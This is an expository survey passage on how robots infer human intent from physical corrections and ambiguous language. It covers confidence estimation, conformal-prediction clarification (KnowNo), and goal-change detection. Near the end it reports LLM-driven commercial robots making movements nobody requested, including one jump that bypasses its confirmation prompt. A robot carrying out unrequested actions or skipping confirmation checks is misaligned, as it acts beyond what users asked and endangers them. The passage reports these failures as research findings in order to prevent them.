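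If β is 0, each push has a probability of one third. If β is 3, someone who wants the cup near the table pushes down with a probability of 0.79, back with 0.18 and sideways with 0.04. Someone who wants it away from the laptop pushes sideways with a probability of 0.91 and in each of the other two directions with 0.05. Each of the four combinations of goal and β starts with a probability of 0.25.

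| Objective | β | After a push down | After a push back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the table | 3 | 52% | 20% |
| Near the table | 0 | 22% | 38% |
| Away from the laptop | 3 | 3% | 5% |
| Away from the laptop | 0 | 22% | 38% |

After the push down, the table objective is 75% likely, and if it is right, β is probably 3. After the push back, the table objective is only 57% likely, and β is probably 0 whichever objective is right. A robot that always assumed a β of 3 would put the probability of the table objective at 79% and start lowering the cup.

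The robot can use the result to decide whether to stop and ask, to decide whether to dismiss the push, or to learn from every push in proportion to how well the known objectives explain it. For the first two, it checks whether the most probable β is below some threshold for every objective. With a threshold of 1, the push back fails this test and the push down passes. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that the robot should stop and ask when a misunderstanding could be critical. It can dismiss the push when it is doing a familiar job and only accommodating someone's preferences.

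### Estimating confidence during a push

The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The program looks for the gentlest push u\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and compares the effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. If the person wants something the robot knows about, they should have no reason to push harder than necessary.

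In two dimensions with λ = 1, a push with a force of 3 down and 4 back has |u|² = 25. If only height counts, a push straight down with |u\*|² = 9 would have done the same, so β̂ is 2/32, or about 0.06. If the backward force is 0.5 instead of 4, β̂ is 4.

β̂ depends on λ and on the units, so the researchers calibrated it with recorded pushes from people whose instructions they knew. The calibration gives a probability p that the known features explain a push. The robot then multiplies its usual weight change by p, so a change of 0.4 becomes 0.04 when p is 0.1.

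### What happened with a real arm

For the calibration, twelve people each corrected a seven-joint robot arm while it carried a cup. The estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature they were correcting. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature usually gave confidence estimates near 0, but they still changed the known features noticeably, which is why an ordinary learning program learns the wrong thing from them.

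Another twelve people then corrected the arm while it was learning. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. For each kind of mistake, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable. When the feature was included, the two did not differ significantly. In the questionnaire, people reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated its confidence, but they didn't think it completed the task or understood them any better.

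That last result makes sense, because discounting a push reduces what the robot learns wrongly but doesn't teach it what the person wants. The study had only twelve participants, ten of whom had a technical background. The researchers also showed everyone the path the arm should take, which gave them a correct answer to measure against but removed any uncertainty about what the person wanted.

Bobu and colleagues also tested the full calculation on demonstrations, in which twelve people guided the arm from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included efficiency, the table and the laptop.

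| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | High confidence in the right objective for 10 of 12 people |
| Keep it away from their own body | no | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | no | For some people, high confidence that they cared about the laptop |
| Keep it close to the table | yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all twelve |

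The third row is the most worrying because it shows that the measure can miss the gap it is meant to find. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot found a wrong explanation that fitted well. A robot with more features has more chances to do this. In the fourth row, the best path by the robot's formula goes straight down to the table and stays there. People lowered the cup gradually, which seemed natural to them, but the robot interpreted this as noise.

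### Asking about something without a name

These experiments tested only the third option, learning less from a push the robot can't explain well. This is reasonable if the robot's original plan is acceptable. In the greenhouse, though, a user who shoves the hose away from the bare lamps may be giving the only warning the robot will get. If the robot's objective has no feature for lamps, it will struggle to explain the shove, learn little from it, and keep spraying. Stopping to ask the user would be much safer.

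But the robot can't ask about a feature it doesn't have. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot with low confidence asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person moves the arm by hand along several paths, each starting where the feature is strong, for example right next to their body. The robot learns the feature from these paths, adds it to the objective with a weight of 0, and then uses the original push to adjust the weight. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) examined how the number of paths affects the result, using sets of 20 paths per feature and 40 for the more complex features.

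In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) point out that when the fit is poor, the robot may be missing a feature, or it may have learned the feature in a way that fails in a new setting. If it learned a new feature after every poor fit, its list would keep growing and it would start to pick up accidental patterns. Their program tries to tell the two cases apart and trains the existing feature further where that is enough.

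### A slip, a new goal or a missing feature

The numbers in the table are the same whether a person wants more space or wants the cup lower but slips and pushes the arm back. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong assumption about how people push. More pushes help distinguish a slip from a wish for more space. If two good pushes down follow the slip, the robot assigns a 59% probability to the person wanting the cup near the table and β being 3. If the person keeps pushing back, the robot assigns a 93% probability to β being 0 after three pushes.

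More pushes don't help if the person changes their mind. Suppose they push down three times, then notice the laptop and push sideways three times. The robot can represent both objectives, and each push serves one of them perfectly. But the robot computes its joint belief as if one objective explained all six pushes, so it assigns a 97% probability to β being 0. Using only the last three pushes, it would assign a 91% probability to the laptop objective with a β of 3. Bobu and colleagues leave changes of mind to future work.

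In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a person and a robot take turns preparing a meal, and the person may switch recipes halfway through without saying so. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and many of the possible ways to make each one. It keeps track of several subsets of the person's past actions, any of which might still be relevant. The robot carries on as long as at least one subset fits a recipe, and infers that the person has switched when none does.

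The program then decides which earlier actions still count, dropping the least general ones first. Fetching fruit, for example, is useful for many dishes, so it probably still matters. The robot also does the widely useful steps itself, which leaves the person with steps that reveal more about the new recipe.

The researchers simulated a person switching from one recipe to another, covering all 870 ordered pairs. Their method detected the new goal sooner than an earlier method that updates its probabilities from the latest action, even when the simulated person made a mistake on 10% of the steps. In a demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender.

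Both methods address cases where nothing on the robot's list fits what the person is doing. Ghose and colleagues assume that the list of goals is complete, so the goal must have changed, whereas Bobu and colleagues conclude that the list is incomplete because they assume the goal has stayed the same. A cook who starts a recipe that isn't on the list would mislead the first robot, and one who switches between two listed recipes would mislead the second. A robot in a real kitchen has to consider both explanations, and may have to ask the cook which is right.

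### When people step in

The confidence measure uses only the push itself, not what the robot was doing beforehand or how long the person let it continue. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing of a correction helps a robot work out early where the person wants the arm to go, but does little to narrow down the exact position.

The timing of people's corrections also depends on how competent they think the robot is. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) tested whether people wait too long to correct a competent robot because they trust it to recover from its mistakes. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people tended to step in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily. An unneeded correction may therefore reflect a wrong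 expectation about what the robot was going to do, but the confidence measure treats it as information about what the person wants.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a program that combines both kinds of evidence, using 876 corrections from 120 people. One part assumes that people prefer the corrected path to the one it replaced. The other assumes that their opinion of the robot falls before they step in, either steadily or after a peak. The first part was better at inferring the person's goal, and the second did well at predicting when people would intervene. Nobody can observe how much a person values each movement, so these two tasks served as indirect tests.

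The pushes and their timing provide no information about a robot that works unattended, because its user is not there to push it. The user may discover a problem, such as a burnt greenhouse, only on returning.

### What people say after one session

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that researchers rely too heavily on questionnaires, usually a single set of ratings after a brief encounter. Questionnaires seem a more direct way to find out what people expect, but people's ratings don't always match their behaviour. In an earlier study the paper cites, people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but still carried out its irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests.

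The teaching studies show a milder version of this. The RiddleBot's teachers taught better with mismatch feedback but didn't report understanding the robot better. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught more informatively when the learner detected their false beliefs and adapted its feedback. They rated this learner's feedback the most useful, but many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or impossible to tell apart.

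The other problem is that expectations change. Appearance and novelty dominate first impressions, and the novelty wears off over weeks. A robot that keeps learning may improve while its user still relies on what the first demonstration showed. Its hardware may also deteriorate while the user's confidence grows. Pagliarani and colleagues are most concerned about the person who trusts a robot too much after many uneventful handovers, because a single-session study can't include that person. The RiddleBot study and the robot arm experiments didn't follow anyone over weeks either.

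They recommend repeated sessions and more attention to what people do, and they propose a way to estimate expectations from behaviour. People first demonstrate how they expect the robot to move. For each movement, the program multiplies its probability in these demonstrations by the probability that people let the robot make it without stepping in, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of demonstrations take a cup over the table and 40% take it around. If people let the robot finish the first path 50% of the time and the second 90% of the time, the estimates become about 45% for the path over the table and 55% for the path around it.

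But people may leave a movement uncorrected because they expected it, because they weren't watching, or because they trusted the robot to know better. After many handovers with the overconfident user, the formula would count almost any movement as expected. Pagliarani and colleagues would therefore check the estimate against questionnaires about surprise and predictability, and against how well people can anticipate the robot's next move.

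## Robots instructed in ordinary language

Most owners of a household robot will tell it what to do in ordinary sentences, which often could mean several things. A language model can turn such a sentence into an action, but it may choose the wrong meaning without signalling doubt. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that limits how often this happens by having the robot ask before acting when its reading is uncertain.

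### Two bowls and a microwave

A person asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The method, which Ren and colleagues call KnowNo, has four steps:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
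2. The model has to name the correct option by its letter. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Language models tend to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, so scores for whole sentences would partly measure length. Scoring single letters avoids this. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the share of cases in which their simulated robot asked for help rose from 18% to 32% in one test and from 79% to 100% in another.

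The scores don't show how likely the model is to be right. It may give its top-scoring option 90% and still be wrong a third of the time. The threshold therefore comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that compares a model's scores with cases whose answers are known.

### The 341st smallest score

Ren and colleagues collected 400 such cases, the *calibration set*. Each consists of a scene, an instruction and the option that matches what the person wanted. For each case, the program calculates

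1 − the model's score for the correct option

A large result means that the model gave the right answer little credit. The program sorts the 400 results from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1) · (1 − ε)⌉

Here N is the number of cases, ε is the share of errors the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 cases and an error limit of 15%, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the program takes the 341st smallest result. If that result is 0.79, an option passes when its score is at least 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

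| Option | Score for "the bowl" | Score for "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.07 | 0.01 |

If the person says "the bowl", two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. Only one passes if the person says "the plastic bowl", and the robot goes ahead. With an error limit of 5%, the program would take the 381st result, which would lower the threshold and lead to more questions.

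This works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the other 400, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the order. The correct option passes whenever that result lands in the first 341 places, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%.

This argument holds however good the language model is. A poor model gives correct answers low scores, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, for example, which tended to favour the letters D and E, the robot would have asked in 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%, but its plans would still have been right 87% of the time.

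The 85% figure is also an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected. The designer collects only one, and taking the 341st result would give a rate below 85% for nearly half of the possible sets, though rarely by more than a few points. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule, under which 99% of calibration sets give a rate of at least 85%. By their formula, this means taking the 357th result.

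In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps can't count as separate cases. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and give it the lowest score among its correct steps. If these score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the task scores 0.3. The program then uses the resulting threshold at every step, and the error limit covers the whole task.

### What the error limit covers

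Over many new situations like those in the calibration set, the correct option will pass at least 85% of the time. If people answer correctly whenever the robot asks, the robot will end up with the right plan at least that often.

The 85% is an average over all requests, so the robot may be much less likely to understand a particular one. Suppose 80% of requests are clear and the robot always gets them right. It could then misread three quarters of the others, including every request about a bowl, and still understand 85% overall.

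The errors may also be concentrated where nobody can catch them. If the robot asks and the correct option is missing, the person can stop it. But if only one option passes and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. If a robot asked in two thirds of cases and all its errors fell in the remaining third, it would be wrong in 45% of the cases where it acted without asking.

The guarantee no longer applies when situations differ from the calibration set, such as a kitchen with unfamiliar objects or a user who phrases instructions differently. Ren and colleagues also assume that the language model has a correct list of the objects, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that people answer its questions faithfully.

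The guarantee also doesn't cover side effects. "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" is still the correct option even if there is a fork in the bowl or the robot breaks a glass on the way. The greenhouse bounds would include the broken glass because they compare complete end states, whereas KnowNo compares only descriptions of the next step.

### How often the robot asked

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. The tests used instructions that were vague in three ways, with 200 trials of each and a target success rate of 85%. Overall, KnowNo's success rate was closer to the target than those of the five alternatives.

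| What was vague | Example | Share of trials with a question |
|---|---|---|
| The object | "receptacle" for a bowl | 18% |
| The number | "a few blocks" | 79% |
| The position | "next to the green bowl" | 69% |

The researchers then tested two physical set-ups. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, but the instruction revealed only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot picked things up and put them away in an office kitchen. The researchers mainly compared their method with a simpler one that adds options, starting with the most likely, until the options' scores add up to a fixed total. They set that total so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

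| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Fixed total | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Fixed total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Robots using KnowNo asked questions less often than those using the simpler method, but they still asked often. When the kitchen robot never asked, its first choice was wrong in 38% of tasks. If the tasks were comparable, then with KnowNo it asked about something it would have got right anyway in at least 29% of them. The assumption that the robot can carry out its plan also matters a lot, since the kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%.

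Many of the instructions were deliberately vague, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might need to ask fewer questions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites research estimating that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which someone follows instructions.

### Which questions are worth asking

AmbiK is a set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. One version of each is clear, such as a request to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the other just says "a mug" when there is also a glass one. Ivanova and colleagues sort the vague versions by what the robot needs to know:

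- *Preferences* (42% of pairs), such as which mug the person likes. The robot should always ask.
- *Common sense* (42.5%), such as which appliance toasts bread. The robot should rarely ask.
- *Safety* (15.5%), such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should usually know, but an unnecessary question is less of a nuisance here.

By this standard, a good robot would usually put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking. KnowNo and two other methods based on conformal prediction all had trouble with these instructions. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a language model's internal probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. The conformal guarantee holds for any scores, but poor scores make the robot ask at the wrong times. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all several generations old.

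Training can make the scores single out the correct option more often. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a penalty during training whenever a wrong option passes the threshold along with the correct one. The penalty is the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong option exceeds the threshold. In the bowl example, the metal bowl scores 0.33 and the threshold is 0.21, so the penalty would be 0.12.

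The trained model was calibrated on 400 simulated missions in a small grid world, with a target success rate of 95%. The robot asked a question at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, and the share of missions without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. On a grid with different objects, questions fell from 11.7% to 6% of steps. The success rate there stayed above 95%, although the guarantee no longer applied.

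These missions leave little doubt about what the user wants. A robot told to put the yellow ball next to the red key would mostly have been unsure which way to turn. Better training reduces such questions, but it can't show the robot which of two suitable mugs a person would like.

### When the robot can't do what the user wants

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their program generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a model describe these outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then scores the descriptions together with the option "none of the above". What the robot does depends on which options pass:

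- If only one movement passes, the robot carries it out.
- If several options pass, it asks what the user meant.
- If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the user to guide the arm, and learns from the correction.

One instruction is to put a block into the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. Suppose all ten movements end in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model is overconfident that this is correct. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the user might want and how likely each possibility is, and then score the options for each one:

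P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) · P(intention | instruction)

If the model assigns a 90% probability to the user being right-handed, "none of the above" gets a score of about 0.1, because no available movement would suit a left-handed user. The method relies on the model inferring what the user left unsaid, which smaller language models did badly in Sikes and Sreedharan's planning tests.

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, and tested it on 40 more. It reached the 85% target with fewer questions than the other methods that reached it. A version prompted to reason step by step asked for clarification nearly every time.

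When a physical robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, choosing movements with an uncalibrated model raised the success rate by 45% for clear instructions but only 15% for ambiguous ones. Calibrating the model and letting the robot ask questions added another 15% for ambiguous instructions. People had to take over 6% of the time, compared with 10% when they stepped in whenever they saw fit. The 6% figure counts each question as a single moment of effort, but a user may need much longer to answer one.

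*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running complete tasks, so the error limit applies to whether the task succeeds and accounts for any later problems caused by an early mistake.

### Questions people can answer

KnowNo also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. If they answered 5% of questions incorrectly, the success rate of a robot that asks in 67% of cases could fall by up to 3.4 percentage points, from 85% to just under 82%.

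Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, try to make the questions easier. Their program looks for the feature that best narrows down the candidates, measured by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose there are four bowls, each equally likely to be the right one, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Two are large and two are small, while three are white and one is blue. A question about size always leaves two bowls, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so its gain is 1 bit. A question about colour leaves three bowls three times out of four and one bowl otherwise, so its gain is only 0.81 bits, and the robot should ask about size.

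If two features are equally informative, the program picks the one that people find easier to remember, based on a study in which 1,200 people looked at pictures of objects, closed them, and ranked features such as colour, shape and material. In a test with 120 scenes, the method identified the right object 88.5% of the time. The test used only the first question and left out objects that the vision model had missed, so it shows how well people can answer but not how well a whole conversation would go.

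### A remark that becomes a movement

All these methods start from an instruction, but in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied commercial robots that sometimes move without one. They tested three humanoids (the Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1) and a robot dog (the Unitree Go2).

In these robots, a large language model reads the user's words and writes a reply. If it thinks the user wants a movement, it adds a command. Other software turns the command into one of the robot's built-in skills, and a smaller execution model controls the motors. Huang and colleagues compare the user's intent, I_U, with the large model's interpretation, I_L, and the execution model's interpretation, I_S. If all three agree, the robot does what the user wants. The researchers sorted the disagreements they found into three types:

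| Type of failure | Pattern | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation misalignment | I_U = I_L ≠ I_S | A user asks for program code that mentions a movement, and the robot performs the movement | 78 |
| Intent misinterpretation | I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S | A user says that an explanation is of no use, and the robot walks | 70 |
| Hallucinated completion | I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S | A user asks whether the robot can imagine a soft embrace, and it performs a hug | 1,240 |

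In the code example, the large model correctly identifies that the user wants something to read. But the software that processes its reply searches for text that looks like a command and executes it. Calibrating the large model would not prevent this error, because it happens after the model has made its choice. A safety check can fail for the same reason. The Go2 normally asks for confirmation before it jumps forward, but if the large model detects no request to jump, the user gets no confirmation prompt, and the later software can still start the jump.

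The walking example is a problem for any method that relies on questions. The large model sent a question about whether the user meant one metre to the left, but it sent a walking command with it, and the robot moved without waiting for an answer.

The other two types share the same pattern but differ in whether the large model misinterpreted the user's words or interpreted them correctly and then added a goal that the instruction didn't contain. Telling the two apart is partly a matter of judgement, so the finding that 89.3% of the failures were hallucinated completions depends on how the researchers classified each failure.

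### Counts and rates

The 1,388 failures come from a study with 133,400 runs. The researchers didn't measure how often these robots misread people in ordinary conversation, and dividing failures by runs would not show it, because a program chose the inputs to provoke unrequested movements and the researchers counted each distinct failure once.

Nearly half of the failures (658) also come from set-ups in which the researchers had connected the G1 and the Go2 to another large model, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hallucinated completions make up 91% of the other 730 failures, so the main finding doesn't depend on that change.

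The number of failures depended heavily on the personality chosen for the robot. With the same body and the same 19 actions, the Booster K1 failed 140 times as "Alien" and never as "Ella". The AgiBot X2 has 56 actions and failed once, so the number of actions a robot has is a poor guide to how often it will misread someone.

The failures were only partly repeatable. When the researchers repeated ten inputs that had made the G1 move, it performed the same action in 71.7% of trials, and in 50% when they paraphrased the inputs. An owner who repeats a remark to find out what triggered the robot may therefore see it do nothing.

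Of 1,783 commands that reached the G1, 48% failed because the robot was in the wrong position, for example sitting when the command was to walk. Comparing end states would show no difference in such a case, even though the robot had misread the user.

### How the tests established what the user wanted

Huang and colleagues used software to make sure that no input contained a command, and took this to mean that the user wanted no movement. They didn't ask any users what they meant. In some tests, the input could still suggest an action, as a musical note suggests dancing. In others, it had to be unrelated to what the robot did, and a separate language model checked this after the robot had moved.

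This rule is reasonable when the action is a jump or a punch, but less so when a companion robot offers a hug after someone mentions an embrace, since some owners bought the robot for that. People also make requests without giving a command. If a greenhouse owner remarked that the plants looked dry and the robot fetched the pail, most owners would be pleased, but the rule could count the action as a hallucinated completion, and a robot that ignored the remark would pass the test.

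### Sorting the failures

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader classification of safety problems for robots that do many kinds of work. It distinguishes *contextual hazards*, where safety depends on the situation; *misalignment*, where a robot violates people's values although the user means no harm; and *adversarial actors*, who misuse or attack the robot. Two of the group, Anushri Dixit and Anirudha Majumdar, also worked on KnowNo.

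The metal bowl is a contextual hazard. Sinha and colleagues would call it a matter of *semantic safety*, because the robot has to know what microwaves do to metal to recognize the danger, and the bowl's position alone isn't enough. Their own examples include a blanket on a space heater and uncut blueberries for a one-year-old.

They divide misalignment by where it occurs:

- *Reasoning misalignment* is a fault in the plan, as when a robot considers cutting a building's power outside scheduled maintenance.
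- *Action misalignment* is a fault in how the robot carries out a good plan, as when it picks up a bag of chips and crushes them.
- *Reasoning-action misalignment* is a contradiction between the two. It includes doing the right thing for the wrong reasons.

Huang and colleagues' translation failures are clear cases of reasoning-action misalignment, since the robot moves even though the large model planned no movement. Misinterpretations and hallucinated completions are closer to reasoning misalignment because the plan is already wrong. The match is loose, though, because Sinha and colleagues mean plans that violate a norm, and a robot that walks a short way across the room may go against only the user's wish to be left alone.

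Huang and colleagues' scheme records which action the robot performs, not how well, so it leaves out crushed chips. The KnowNo robot's failures to carry out a correct plan don't necessarily count as misalignment either, because Sinha and colleagues use that term only for what a robot *should* do, not what it can do.

The classification also depends on the speaker. A jump that an owner sets off by accident is misalignment, but if a stranger uses the same words to cause the same jump on purpose, it belongs under adversarial actors. Huang and colleagues wrote their study with such a stranger in mind, but their three types would apply to either speaker.

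Sinha and colleagues add that a robot can feel unsafe without causing any harm, for instance because its user can't predict how it will respond. An unexpected hug could have that effect. Neither the KnowNo tests nor the commercial-robot study measured whether users felt unsafe.

### Who decides what an instruction means

In most of the KnowNo tests, a program drew a goal at random, such as putting the yellow block to the left of the green bowl, and then made it vaguer by replacing "to the left of" with "next to". The original goal counted as the correct interpretation, so the person in these tests always wanted one particular side, and each side was equally likely. A real person who says "next to" may not care which side, and then the robot doesn't need to ask. Some of the kitchen tests allowed for this by accepting either Coke or Pepsi when someone wanted a cola. Of the two bowls, only the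 plastic one was correct, because the other can't safely go in the microwave.

Other researchers rely on their own judgement of what is clear. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) uses 40 instructions that the researchers labelled by hand as ambiguous or not, considering how someone might misread them during an operation. A surgical team used to working together might label some of them differently. Ivanova and colleagues appeal to conversational norms, under which a robot should wash the vegetables for a salad without asking, and a user who wants them unwashed has to say so.

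These choices affect who is to blame for a misunderstanding. Under Ivanova and colleagues' rule, a user who leaves out an unusual wish is to blame. A robot that moves without a command is always at fault under Huang and colleagues' rule. KnowNo leaves the decision to the user only when the robot asks. Otherwise the decision depends on the calibration set, and therefore on whoever labelled it.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases at home, with its owner stating what they meant each time. That would replace the researchers' judgement with the owner's, but the owner would need some patience, since labelling 400 cases took the researchers about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks.

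KnowNo would not help a user who doesn't know what an option will lead to. Suppose the greenhouse robot asks whether to use the pail or the hose. The user learns from the question that the robot can use the hose, but the question doesn't mention the lamps. If the user picks the hose because it sounds quicker, the greenhouse burns down, even though the robot has read the instruction correctly by KnowNo's standard.
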